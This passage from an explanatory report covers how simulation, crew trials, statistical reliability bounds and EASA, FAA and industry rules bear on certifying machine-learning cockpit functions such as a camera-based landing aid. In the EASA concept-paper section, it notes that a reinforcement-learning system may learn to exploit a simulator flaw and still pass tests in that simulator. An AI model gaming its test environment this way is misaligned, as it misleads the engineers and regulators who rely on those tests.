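By day, the rendered images seem almost as useful as the photographs, but there were ten times as many of them, from 199 airports instead of 19, so their variety may have made up for a lack of realism. Adding the 1,000 photographs to the rendered set increased the number of images by only a tenth but raised the daytime score by about nine points, so the photographs probably contained something that the renderings lacked.

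The network trained only on daytime photographs nearly stopped working at night. Training on rendered night images helped greatly, but the best night score was still far below the best daytime score. This could be because the rendered images were unrealistic or because runways are harder to find in the dark. Training another network on real night photographs would help separate the two explanations.

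The real images also have labelling errors. Chigot and colleagues labelled them automatically from satellite positions, so a badly calibrated sensor or a cloud over the runway could produce a wrong label. A network that finds the runway correctly would then score lower. Developers who want to measure the simulator's realism should check the labels before attributing low scores to the renderings.

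Rendering also affects what the pilot sees. An ordinary simulator display is far dimmer than the sun. Testers could use a recorded image to reproduce a network error caused by glare and still give the pilot an unrealistically clear view of the runway. A pilot in the simulator would catch an error that a dazzled pilot might miss.

### The X-62A: from simulation to a real fighter

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 fighter that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. In December 2022, machine-learning agents trained in simulation flew it for the first time. The flights were partly for Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that uses dogfights to develop and test AI. A safety pilot was on board to take control if needed. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) quotes the programme's manager, who reported no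 major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he did not specify.

Correcting such differences was part of the plan. Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* describes 12 flight tests that month by DARPA's programme and a related Air Force one. Engineers on the Air Force programme could update an agent using flight data and fly it again within hours. By 2023, the X-62A was flying mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

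The software changes averaged nearly 4,800 lines per flight, but this figure does not measure the simulator's error, because some changes may have added abilities or tightened limits instead of correcting mistakes. It does show how far the software was from finished when it left the simulator. An airline function would need new evidence after each such change.

Safety pilots never had to disconnect the AI during the dogfights, even when the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. This is strong evidence that learned control can transfer from simulation to a full-sized aircraft. It provides little evidence about whether an ordinary pilot would catch a failure, since the safety pilots were there to watch for one.

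The early flights also avoided most of the difficulty of handling real inputs. The opponents in December 2022 were simulated. As late as 2025, *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*, a paper by an Air Force test pilot, noted that the aircraft did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. The aircraft has since begun to use live sensor data. Military Aerospace's *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* reports 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights in which an infrared sensor supplied the AI with the target's location.

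*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a simulation of the X-62A aircraft based on flight-test data. Engineers fitted a simple mathematical model, with time delays, to the data at each of several flight conditions, then joined the models together. The data best support the simulation near those conditions.

*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a learned controller that steers a small unmanned aircraft towards a target. At first, interceptions often failed in flight, and the researchers could not tell whether the controller or the system that located the target caused the failures. To test the controller alone, they replaced the real target with a virtual one whose position they knew. The controller then intercepted it much as it had in simulation.

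The simulation differed from real flight in two other ways. In earlier flights, the controller received data 10 to 20 times a second, although it had trained with 40 to 50 updates a second. Each simulated run also ended when the aircraft reached the target, so the simulation never showed what happened next. In flight, the aircraft passed through the virtual target and sometimes turned sharply to reach it again. Tests of the landing system could have a similar gap if every simulated approach ended when the pilot took over, because testers would never see what the function does during the go-around.

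*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) also reports flight tests on the X-62A, in this case of a run-time monitor with a human pilot. The monitor repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight. When the predicted path comes close to a limit, the monitor gradually blends the pilot's commands with that manoeuvre. Earlier research on this kind of monitor for fixed-wing aircraft had been limited to theory and simulation. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the monitor kept the aircraft within its limits on altitude, acceleration and location, even when the pilot tried to break them. The prediction relies on a model of the aircraft, so these flights also tested whether that model was good enough for the manoeuvres flown.

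### Validating a simulator for a stated purpose

No simulator is realistic in every respect, so engineers validate each one for a particular use. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* defines intended use as the expected purpose and application of a model or simulation. The standard exists because decision makers often misjudge the risk they are taking when nobody has properly assessed a simulation's uncertainties, as NASA explained in an earlier edition.

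For the landing system, "realistic enough to test the function" would be too vague. Each question needs its own comparison with real flight:

| What the simulator is for | What has to be realistic | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out whether the network sees the runway in low sun | Glare, reflections and the camera's response | Photographs from the same viewpoint in the same light |
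| Finding out whether a late go-around stays above 10 metres | Engine response, aerodynamics and the feel of the controls | Recorded go-arounds at similar weights and speeds |
| Finding out whether pilots notice a slow drift | The outside view, the pilot's other tasks and expectations | Where pilots look, and when they correct small errors, on ordinary flights |

Engineers then decide how large a difference they can accept, preferably before they see the results. If the go-around has only two metres to spare, a simulated aircraft that loses three metres less height than the real one is unsuitable, however convincing it feels to the pilot. Engineers also have to record the conditions of the comparison, because a good match on dry runways at noon would not validate the simulator for wet runways at sunset.

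The current version of the standard, from NASA (2024), requires a risk assessment and separates the credibility of a simulation's capability from the credibility of its results. A well-tested simulator can still give poor results if someone enters the wrong wind. Engineers grade both on a scale from 0 to 4, according to the engineering software company ESRD, which describes the grades as a ranking of process maturity. Because the grades are ranks and not probabilities, averaging them would be misleading. A top grade for the aircraft's movements cannot make up for a low one for the pilot's expectations. NASA's accompanying handbook (2026) adds guidance on applying the standard to AI models.

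Approval of a simulator for pilot training means that pilots can learn and demonstrate the required skills in it. It does not establish that the simulator is realistic enough to test a machine-learning function. A pilot can learn to recover from a stall that the instructor has announced, but that exercise does not measure how long an unprepared pilot takes to respond. The visual display is designed to give a person the right cues for landing, not to provide input to a neural network. Training approval also does not cover how the simulator behaves in failures that only the new function can cause.

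The simulator's model of the aircraft may also be uncertain outside normal flight. Manufacturers have little flight data from full stalls, so some specialists reasoned that analysis, wind-tunnel data and advice from a pilot who had stalled the aircraft would be enough to build a satisfactory training model. *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training* pointed out that no data existed to confirm this. Pilots may still learn to lower the nose from a rough model, even if it is too inaccurate to show how much height they would lose.

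### Can an inaccurate simulator still rank designs?

Developers often want to know which of two designs is safer, and an inaccurate simulator may be good enough for that. If it makes every pilot respond two seconds too fast, the measured difference in response time between two alerts is still correct. In Landman's experiment, each pilot flew the same simulated stall with and without a warning, so errors in the simulated aircraft affected both flights. The result is good evidence that surprise makes recovery worse, even if exact response times would differ in the air.

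The argument fails when the simulator's error affects one design more than the other. Suppose one version of the landing system warns the pilot with a loud alarm and another with a small change on the display. In the simulator, pilots expect trouble and watch the display closely, so they respond to the alarm in 3 seconds and to the display change in 2.5. On a routine flight, surprise might add 2 seconds to the alarm response and 6 to the display response. Pilots would then respond to the alarm 3.5 seconds sooner, and choosing the design that did better in the simulator would have been a mistake.

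Such reversals occur in real data. For the milder fault, the pilot model that Eraslan and colleagues tested ranked the alert timings differently from the three people who flew with them. The ranking of the runway networks also depends on the test. The network trained only on real daytime photographs scored slightly higher by day than the one trained only on rendered images, but 28 points lower at night. Anyone comparing them only by day would have chosen the first network, even though it almost fails at night.

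Developers can test a ranking of designs by varying the conditions they are least sure about, such as the pilot's expectations or the brightness of the sun. If one design stays ahead throughout, the ranking is fairly reliable. If the order changes, they need better data on the condition that changed it. Where it is safe, they can also check the ranking by making a few real flights with both designs.

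Even a correct ranking of designs cannot show that the better one is safe enough. A design that reduces late takeovers from 20% to 10% is clearly an improvement, but a safety assessment requires an estimate of how often pilots will be late in service. The simulator's absolute figures therefore have to be right, or the developer has to know whether they are too high or too low. If testers have good reason to think that pilots respond faster in the simulator than in flight, they can reject a design that fails there with some confidence, but a narrow pass is weak evidence that the design is safe enough.

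## How much risk can simulated runs rule out?

Tests with real crews in a simulator can show that a failure is uncommon, but not that it is as rare as aviation requires. If 30 crews all catch a silent failure, similar crews might still miss it up to 9.5% of the time. A computer can add a billion fast-time runs, but those runs rely on assumptions about how pilots behave and how often each scenario occurs, so they cannot show whether those assumptions are right.

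### From perfect runs to a bound

Suppose a failure has probability p on every run and the runs do not affect one another. The chance of n runs in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want the largest p that could still plausibly produce a perfect record. By convention they draw the line at 5%, so they solve

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If n simulated runs produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is about 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the failure probability is below about 3 in 1,000 with 95% confidence.

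Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that 95% confidence in a bound means a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The probability that the system is better than the bound can differ from 95%, because it also depends on how good the system was likely to be before testing.

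The same rule applies to hours of operation. To show that a failure occurs less than once in a billion flight hours, testers need about three billion failure-free hours, in conditions that occur as often as in real operation. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many hours. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that the Airbus A320 series had by then made over 62 million flights. If those flights averaged two hours and a function worked perfectly on all of them, that record would show that it fails less than about once in 41 million hours.

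### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing could not demonstrate such low rates for software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait 114 years.

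Engineers had hoped to avoid this problem by fixing faults as they appeared and projecting the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. For one program, the projected failure rate reached the required level after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Faster testing helps only with systems that receive inputs slowly. Even for a program with one input a minute, tested at 1,000 times normal speed, finding the last fault would take 42 years.

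Another hope was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine their outputs by voting. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about once in ten billion hours. But if they failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program, versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

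Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayesian reasoning, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as results arrive. For an assessor with no prior knowledge, the chance that a system survives another t hours after t₀ perfect ones is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is therefore one half, and the chance of a billion is about one in a million. An assessor can reach a stronger conclusion only by starting with a stronger belief, which needs its own evidence. A developer's good record provides some, but not much. If ten earlier projects all met their targets, the same kind of calculation gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of doing so.

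Later Bayesian work requires less evidence at approval. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* points out that regulators do not need to predict an aircraft type's whole service life when they approve it. About 1,000 test flights and good grounds for thinking the software is fault-free can support confidence in the first six months of service with a few aircraft. Those months then provide evidence for the next six with a larger fleet. Zhao, Salako and colleagues agree that failure-free operation alone cannot establish the highest reliability levels, but think combining it with other verification evidence may raise the level that assessors can support.

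This reply does not work well for learned functions. An assessor might reasonably believe that a short, carefully checked program has no faults, but a neural network that reads camera images will almost certainly be wrong on some of them. The assessor has to estimate how often, mainly from tests. Gradual introduction also exposes the first passengers to whatever risk the tests missed.

Engineers still disagree about what to conclude from these limits. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, report that some respected practitioners refuse to assign probabilities to design faults because they think doing so invites self-delusion. Others defend certification based on good development practice on the grounds that proof is impossible. Strigini (2025) acknowledges that scheduled air travel is nevertheless remarkably safe. That record is the best argument for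 existing practice, but it comes mostly from software whose behaviour engineers could trace to written requirements.

### Thirty crews and one silent failure

Suppose testers make the example landing system drift sideways without an alert, once for each of 30 crews, and every crew notices in time. Solving the equation with n = 30 gives an upper limit of 9.5% on the miss rate. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 crews without a miss.

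If one of the 30 crews fails to notice, the upper limit rises to about 15%, and showing a rate below 1% takes 473 crews. Developers may respond to the miss by improving the display, but they have to start counting again because the 29 successes came with the old one. Keeping those successes while discarding the miss would make the new display look better than the evidence allows.

Multiplying the miss rate by the frequency of the silent failure shows how often an uncaught failure might occur in service. The table uses an assumed rate of one silent drift by the landing system per 100,000 flight hours.

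| Crews tested, with no misses | Highest plausible miss rate | Possible rate of uncaught failures | Strictest target met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | About one in a million hours | Major |
| 299 | 1% | One in 10 million hours | Hazardous |
| About 30,000 | 0.01% | One in a billion hours | Catastrophic |

Thirty crews are therefore a reasonable test for a major failure, but they fall short by a factor of nearly ten for a hazardous one and by far more for a catastrophic one. Even meeting the catastrophic rate would not be sufficient, because no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe.

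The FAA does not assign probabilities to crew error when it approves a design, so an applicant would not normally submit this calculation. It is still a useful check on the assumption that crews will respond correctly. The frequency of the silent failure also needs evidence. Showing with 95% confidence that it happens no more than once in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours without a silent failure.

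Making the failure rarer may be cheaper than testing more crews. If a run-time monitor cut silent failures to one per million hours, testing 30 crews would be enough for the hazardous target, provided all of them succeeded. But the errors the monitor misses may also be the hardest for pilots to notice, so the 30 crews would have to be tested on those errors rather than typical ones.

### When the runs are not independent

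The bound assumes that each crew is drawn independently from the crews who will use the system. Suppose the 30 crews come from six airlines, five from each, and that crews trained by the same airline always respond alike. The test then contains only six independent results, and the bound on the miss rate rises from 9.5% to 39%. If training makes crews similar but not identical, the bound lies between those figures. Having each of the 30 crews fly ten times does not give 300 independent results, because a crew's habits persist and because the crew expects more failures after the first.

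Salako and Zhao show that dependence between test results can badly mislead an assessor. In their model of software tests, each result can depend on the previous one. In the extreme case, every later result repeats the first, so a system that fails one demand in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of passing a test of any length.

They also found that more successes can eventually reduce confidence. If an assessor thinks the results may be positively correlated, and makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that view, confidence rises at first and then falls towards zero. After enough perfect results, it becomes more plausible that the tests were too easy or that the testers failed to recognise failures. With pilots, testers can check for this by including a drift so slow that some crews ought to miss it. If every crew catches it, something about the trial is probably alerting them.

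The network's errors and the pilot's misses can also depend on each other. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this happens with separately written programs because some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one version makes a failure by another more likely. Low sun is a difficult input for both a camera and a pilot. Suppose 90% of silent drifts happen in low sun, where crews miss 40% of them, and crews miss 2% of the others, for an overall miss rate of about 36%. If testers ran all 30 trials under an overcast sky, they would have a better than even chance of seeing no misses, and would then report an upper limit of 9.5% on the miss rate.

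Testers must also record what kind of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that records without this detail can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. Four errors in 50,000 decisions might be four unnecessary alerts or four silent failures. Some errors are also hard to identify afterwards. When a pilot takes over and goes around, nobody sees whether the landing system would have corrected itself, so testers have to reconstruct the rest of the approach in simulation.

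### Why a billion fast-time runs do not escape the limit

Fast-time simulation can supply enough runs, but every run depends on a pilot model and an assumed frequency for each condition. Suppose silent drifts happen only in low sun, and a simulation is set up with low sun on 1% of approaches, a silent drift on one in 1,000 of those, and a simulated pilot who misses 1% of the drifts. A billion simulated approaches would contain about 100 missed drifts, enough to estimate the simulated rate to within about 20%. The table shows the real rate if low sun actually occurs on 4% of approaches, if real pilots miss 10% of the drifts, or both.

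| What the simulation gets wrong | Real rate of uncaught failures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | One in 10 million approaches |
| Frequency of low sun | One in 2.5 million |
| Pilot's miss rate | One in a million |
| Both | One in 250,000 |

In the last case, the simulation understates the risk by a factor of 40. As with importance sampling, another billion runs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

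A model fitted to real pilots can still be wrong about the rare, slow responses that matter most. Suppose the pilots of 30 crews take four seconds to respond on average, with a standard deviation of one second, and the design allows eight. If response times follow a normal curve, about one pilot in 32,000 is too slow. If they follow a lognormal curve with the same average and spread, which has more very slow responses, about one in 600 is. The choice of curve therefore changes the simulated risk about fiftyfold, but 30 crews would rarely include such a slow response under either curve, so their results can't show which is right. Butler and Finelli made the same point about models of software failure. They argued that experiments can show a model is wrong at failure rates high enough to observe, but can't confirm it at extremely low ones.

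Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that faster, cheaper computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. Doubts about the test equipment and the program that checks whether each run passed then limit what an assessor can claim. If there is a 1% chance that a simulator error hides every failure, no number of perfect runs can raise confidence in the function much above 99%, unless the assessor was already more confident before the test.

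Fast-time runs are still useful for working out what follows from a set of assumptions. They can combine a measured response time with thousands of combinations of wind, weight and height, more than any group of crews could cover. Testers can also vary the pilot's assumed miss rate to see when the design stops meeting its target. If the design passes at 1% and fails at 3%, a trial with 30 crews is too small to distinguish the two rates, and the developers need either more crews or a design that tolerates more misses.

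### Three meanings of coverage

"Complete coverage" in a test report can mean several things. The easiest kind to achieve is coverage of listed factors. The 22 pairwise runs for the landing system cover every pair of listed values, and a computer can verify this exactly. But the runs don't test values between those listed or show how often each combination occurs.

Coverage of the design domain is a stronger claim. It means that the data or runs adequately fill the stated ranges, including combinations of those ranges and the areas near their limits. Learning assurance requires developers to show this for their data.

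EASA commissioned the Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project to study this problem. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million of EU funding. They tried methods on speech recognition for air traffic control, aircraft damage detection, and neural networks for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. EASA (2024) noted that developers often don't address whether their data is complete and representative, and that few tools exist to check this.

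EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* identified more than 15 factors that influence the completeness and representativeness of data, and reviewed over 80 publications and tools. None of the methods tested could isolate the effect of even a few of those factors. Some gave useful information about tables of numbers and images, but the speech experiments produced no helpful results. All the methods needed expert interpretation. The report recommends using the design domain to specify the data in advance, then using the trained model's behaviour to find gaps and biases. This is sensible, but it does not give safety assessors a percentage they could use in a calculation.

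For a risk estimate, it matters most that the test scenarios cover the conditions the system will meet in operation. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, distinguish these conditions from the ones the system is designed for. They compare how often each condition occurs in the test scenarios and in operation, and take half the sum of the absolute differences. If half the test approaches have low sun but only a tenth of real ones do, the mismatch is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because nobody knows the real frequencies exactly, their method estimates them from limited data and gives a range instead of a single value.

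The tests may not cover all real conditions even when the mismatch on this scale is small. The method leaves out conditions outside the design domain and compares only listed categories, so it would miss an unlisted one such as glare from a wet runway. Suppose developers examine 10,000 recorded approaches and find no unlisted hazards. By the rule used earlier, such hazards could still affect up to 3 in 10,000 approaches, or 300 a year in a fleet that makes a million approaches annually.

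Records of past flights also cannot show how a new function will change future ones. Crews with the landing system may accept approaches in haze that they would once have declined, and airlines may use the system at airports with unfamiliar markings. Developers can observe these changes only after the system enters service, so they cannot measure this coverage in advance.

### What an update does to old evidence

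An update can invalidate evidence that took years to collect. Suppose developers retrain the landing system's network because it misjudges the position of newly painted runways. In conventional software, engineers can often trace which functions a change affects. Retraining can adjust every parameter in a network, so it may create errors in conditions unrelated to paint, much as extra training on one part of the runway made a version of Boeing's taxiing system worse overall. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a bad fix can do unlimited harm, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the changed software for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

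*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives partial credit to evidence collected before a change, whereas assessors often reuse all of it or discard it all. In its example, an autonomous vehicle has operated without failure in winter and will now operate in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Under the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that belief and with modest prior confidence in the vehicle, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones. Adding them to 200 failure-free summer scenarios raises confidence from 84% to 90% that fewer than one scenario in 1,000 fails. More winter evidence adds little because it cannot remove the doubt about whether the two seasons are comparable.

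In that example, the conditions changed but the vehicle did not, and the researchers left changes to the system for future work. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier studies that apply similar reasoning to modified vehicles when there is reason to believe the new version is an improvement. For a retrained network, that reason has to come from new tests, because retraining does not guarantee an improvement.

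When a new version of the network replaces the old one, only some of the earlier evidence still applies. Measurements of how much height the aircraft loses in a go-around remain valid if the aircraft is unchanged. Crews' responses to the takeover alert probably carry over if the alert sounds the same and comes at the same heights. The old network's error rate does not carry over. Crews' ability to catch its silent failures carries over only if the new errors look the same from the cockpit. If 299 crews all caught sudden jumps in the guidance and the new version drifts slowly, their success provides little evidence that crews would catch the drift.

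Developers can easily repeat component tests and fast-time runs on every new version, but each trial of a surprise failure needs new crews. Testing four versions a year with 299 new crews each would require nearly 1,200 crews a year. It would be more practical to release fewer versions and first compare the old and new networks on the same recorded approaches. Developers could then reserve new crews for errors that differ in size, speed or timing from those that earlier crews caught.

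## What do aviation authorities ask for, and what must stand beside simulation?

Aviation authorities accept simulation as only part of the evidence for a new cockpit function. They also expect a safety assessment, flight tests, trained crews and monitoring once the function is in service. As of December 2026, most requirements specific to machine learning are still drafts. EASA has proposed general rules but has not yet adapted them to aircraft, the FAA works from a set of principles, and the main industry standard is unfinished. No authority appears to have approved a safety-critical machine-learning function for civil aircraft.

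### The existing rule on crew error

CS 25.1302, in EASA's certification specifications for large aeroplanes, is the rule that bears most directly on tests with pilots. It predates the current work on AI and covers all equipment that the crew use in flight, whether or not it uses machine learning. The FAA has had a nearly identical rule since 2013. An applicant must show that qualified, trained crews can safely perform every task the equipment is meant for, using it alone and in combination with everything else on the flight deck. Crews must have the right controls and clear information. The equipment must behave predictably, let the crew intervene, and help them manage the errors reasonably expected in service.

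The word "predictably" is hard to apply to a neural network, because nobody can say in advance which image will mislead it. But the rule covers only behaviour that matters to the crew's task. A pilot can predict that the example landing system will stop its guidance in thick haze and sound a particular alert. A silent drift is unpredictable however the rule is interpreted, so the applicant has to show that the pilot can notice it and intervene.

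The guidance on this rule describes scenario-based evaluation, in which a sample of crews flies realistic flights with normal and abnormal events while specialists watch for errors and question the crews afterwards. EASA's later proposal, *Regular update of CS-25*, revisits this part of the specifications and also amends the guidance on system safety assessment.

### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

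EASA may refer to its 2024 *Concept Paper* in a certification review item, a document that records how one applicant will deal with an unusual technical question. A developer may therefore have to meet one of the paper's objectives years before that objective becomes a rule, even though the paper is not law and EASA does not present it as definitive guidance.

The paper's human-factors chapter, which includes 34 numbered objectives, covers explanations to the user, human-AI teamwork, interface style, user errors and system failures. An inspector can check some objectives from design documents, but if an objective concerns an effect on the user, only trials can show whether the design achieves it. The table applies this distinction to the landing system.

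| Subject | What documents can show | What needs trials with pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The display includes the computed uncertainty | Pilots who see it rise get ready to take over |
| Teamwork | The manual states who controls speed and who steers | Pilots remember the division when the approach gets busy |
| Interface | Each spoken command has one meaning | The system understands a hurried pilot over cockpit noise |
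| User errors | The system repeats back the selected runway | Pilots notice when it is the wrong one |
| System failures | Every failure that the system can detect has its own message | Pilots deal with the most urgent message first |

EASA's first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, followed in November 2025. It covers Levels 1 and 2, where AI assists or cooperates with a person, and deals with AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA wrote it in response to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* notes that the proposal sets technology-independent requirements instead of adapting existing regulations, so someone still has to work out how they apply to the flight deck.

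A second proposal is meant to do that, and Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that it was due in 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments on the first proposal closed in March, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September. The second proposal had not appeared by then, nor apparently by early December. The law underlying the proposals also changed in July, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended both the AI Act and the EU's basic aviation regulation to simplify how the AI rules apply.

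The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list 17 sets of rules to amend, including those on airworthiness, air operations and crew licensing. The landing system falls under all three because airworthiness rules govern its alerts, operating rules govern when an airline may use it, and licensing rules govern what its pilots must have learned. If the pilots in a simulator trial had four hours of training on the system, the results are weak evidence of how pilots would use it at an airline that provides only one hour.

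In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a draft third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works from explicit facts and rules) and advanced automation, including operations where the human user is remote or absent. Reinforcement learning makes the choice of simulator more important, because a system that practises in a simulator may learn to exploit a flaw in it, and that behaviour would also score well in tests in the same simulator. Where no user is present, testers can no longer rely on someone aboard to catch the error during a trial.

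In a September 2026 paper for civil aviation directors, EASA also proposed that an AI tool an organisation uses in its own work may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. A learned pilot model in fast-time simulation would need qualification under this proposal if its missed alerts feed directly into a risk estimate. If the model only selects scenarios for real crews to fly, the crews check the scenarios it selects, but nobody checks the ones it discards, so its output is still not fully verified.

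The same paper suggests that regulators ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. Boeing's assumptions about 737 MAX pilots would have been hard to defend against that question. The paper also suggests asking whether the validation evidence covers unusual cases and how it connects to the safety assessment. EASA adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

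### The FAA's approach

In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA plans to work within existing aviation requirements where it can, start with lower-risk uses, and rely on industry standards. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which is frozen before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. It wants developers to treat AI as a tool and keep responsibility with people, whereas EASA writes of human-AI teaming.

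Despite their different vocabulary, both authorities' approaches lead to trials with pilots. In the United States, a landing aid for a large aeroplane would still have to satisfy the rule on crew error and the post-MAX requirements on pilot response times. EASA has published far more detailed objectives for AI than the FAA. These give developers early notice of what EASA may ask for, at the risk of tying requirements to the technology of 2024. The FAA's principles will stay current for longer, but developers have to settle more of the detail project by project.

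US research on test methods has also been slow to reach developers. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) evaluates current verification and validation methods and reports that it is still unclear how to certify learned functions with confidence. The work ended in September 2024, and the final report appeared 21 months later.

### The industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983

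Authorities often accept compliance with an industry standard as a way to meet their rules. Since 2019, a joint committee of EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and SAE International, a US engineering standards body, has been writing such a standard for machine learning. It will have two names, ED-324 and ARP6983.

The committee described its draft to the FAA in August 2025, in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The draft separates the "machine learning constituent", one or more models and the data processing they need to run, from the rest of the system. In the landing system, this constituent might be the network and the software that prepares its pictures. Conventional standards would still apply to the software that calculates the aircraft's position from the runway corners.

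The first issue covers only frozen models that learned from labelled examples, and only up to development assurance level C. These levels set how rigorously engineers must develop a component, from A, for components that could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, for those with no effect on safety. Level C normally corresponds to a major failure and level B to a hazardous one, so the limit could exclude even Daedalean's display-only landing system. A developer might still bring the learned part down to level C by adding an independent safeguard, so that both would have to fail to cause the hazard.

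The draft also leaves out human factors, so a developer could meet every objective in it without putting a pilot in a simulator. The committee regards safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", but the right threshold depends on what happens after an error. If pilots catch 99% of wrong positions instead of 90%, a safety assessment can tolerate ten times as many. The developer needs this catch rate from trials before it can apply the standard sensibly.

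A subgroup is preparing a separate report on human factors, which EUROCAE lists as a draft due at the end of 2026. The report will assess concerns and is unlikely to prescribe tests.

The committee missed its target of publishing the standard, ED-324, in June 2026. A first ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments, and the schedule allowed for a public consultation and a second ballot. That June, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development, and ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026) gave a new date of the end of the year. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with worked use cases and a study of reinforcement learning to follow in mid-2027.

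### The closest function to approval

Daedalean's traffic detector has come closest to approval. Its cameras and neural network find other aircraft, including those that do not transmit their position, and alert the pilot. The aeroplane version is called PilotEye and the helicopter version Ailumina Vista. The company applied to EASA and the FAA together for approval at level C.

By June 2025, the project had passed two of four audits, according to AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025). In such reviews, the first two audits usually cover plans and development, and the last two cover verification and the finished product. At the time, Daedalean expected approval by the end of 2025, and CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* gives early 2026 as a later possible date. In October 2025, the pilots' association AOPA reported that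 no safety-critical AI had yet been certified in civil aviation. The aerospace and defence company Destinus (2026) bought Daedalean in January 2026 and stated that civil work would continue, but no approval appears to have followed.

A product description on Sourcehere cites more than 1,200 hours of flight tests along with extensive simulation. Even if the detector never failed in those hours, they would show only that failures occur less often than about once in 400 hours, while the target for major failures is once in 100,000 hours. Flight hours are also a poor measure for a traffic detector because it can miss another aircraft only when one is present.

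The same description stresses that the network always gives the same output for the same image. This makes tests repeatable, but it also means that if the network misses a white glider against a white cloud, it will miss the glider every time it processes that image. The pilot may be the only other safeguard, and pilots who have grown used to the detector may look out of the window less. Flight hours with a test crew do not settle whether they do, but a simulator trial could, by comparing how often pilots spot undetected traffic with and without the system.

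Other cockpit functions are at an earlier stage. AVweb reports that FOR-DEC AI, which helps crews organise information and compare options, reached the final of a competition at EASA's September conference. That result is not evidence of safety. Its maker emphasises that the pilot remains the decision-maker.

### How a run-time monitor switches to a backup

The industry standard ASTM F3269 describes the usual design for run-time monitoring, which has four parts: the complex function, a monitor, a backup that engineers can verify by ordinary methods, and a switch between the function and the backup. EASA also expects an extra layer of protection when the evidence about a learned component leaves too much risk.

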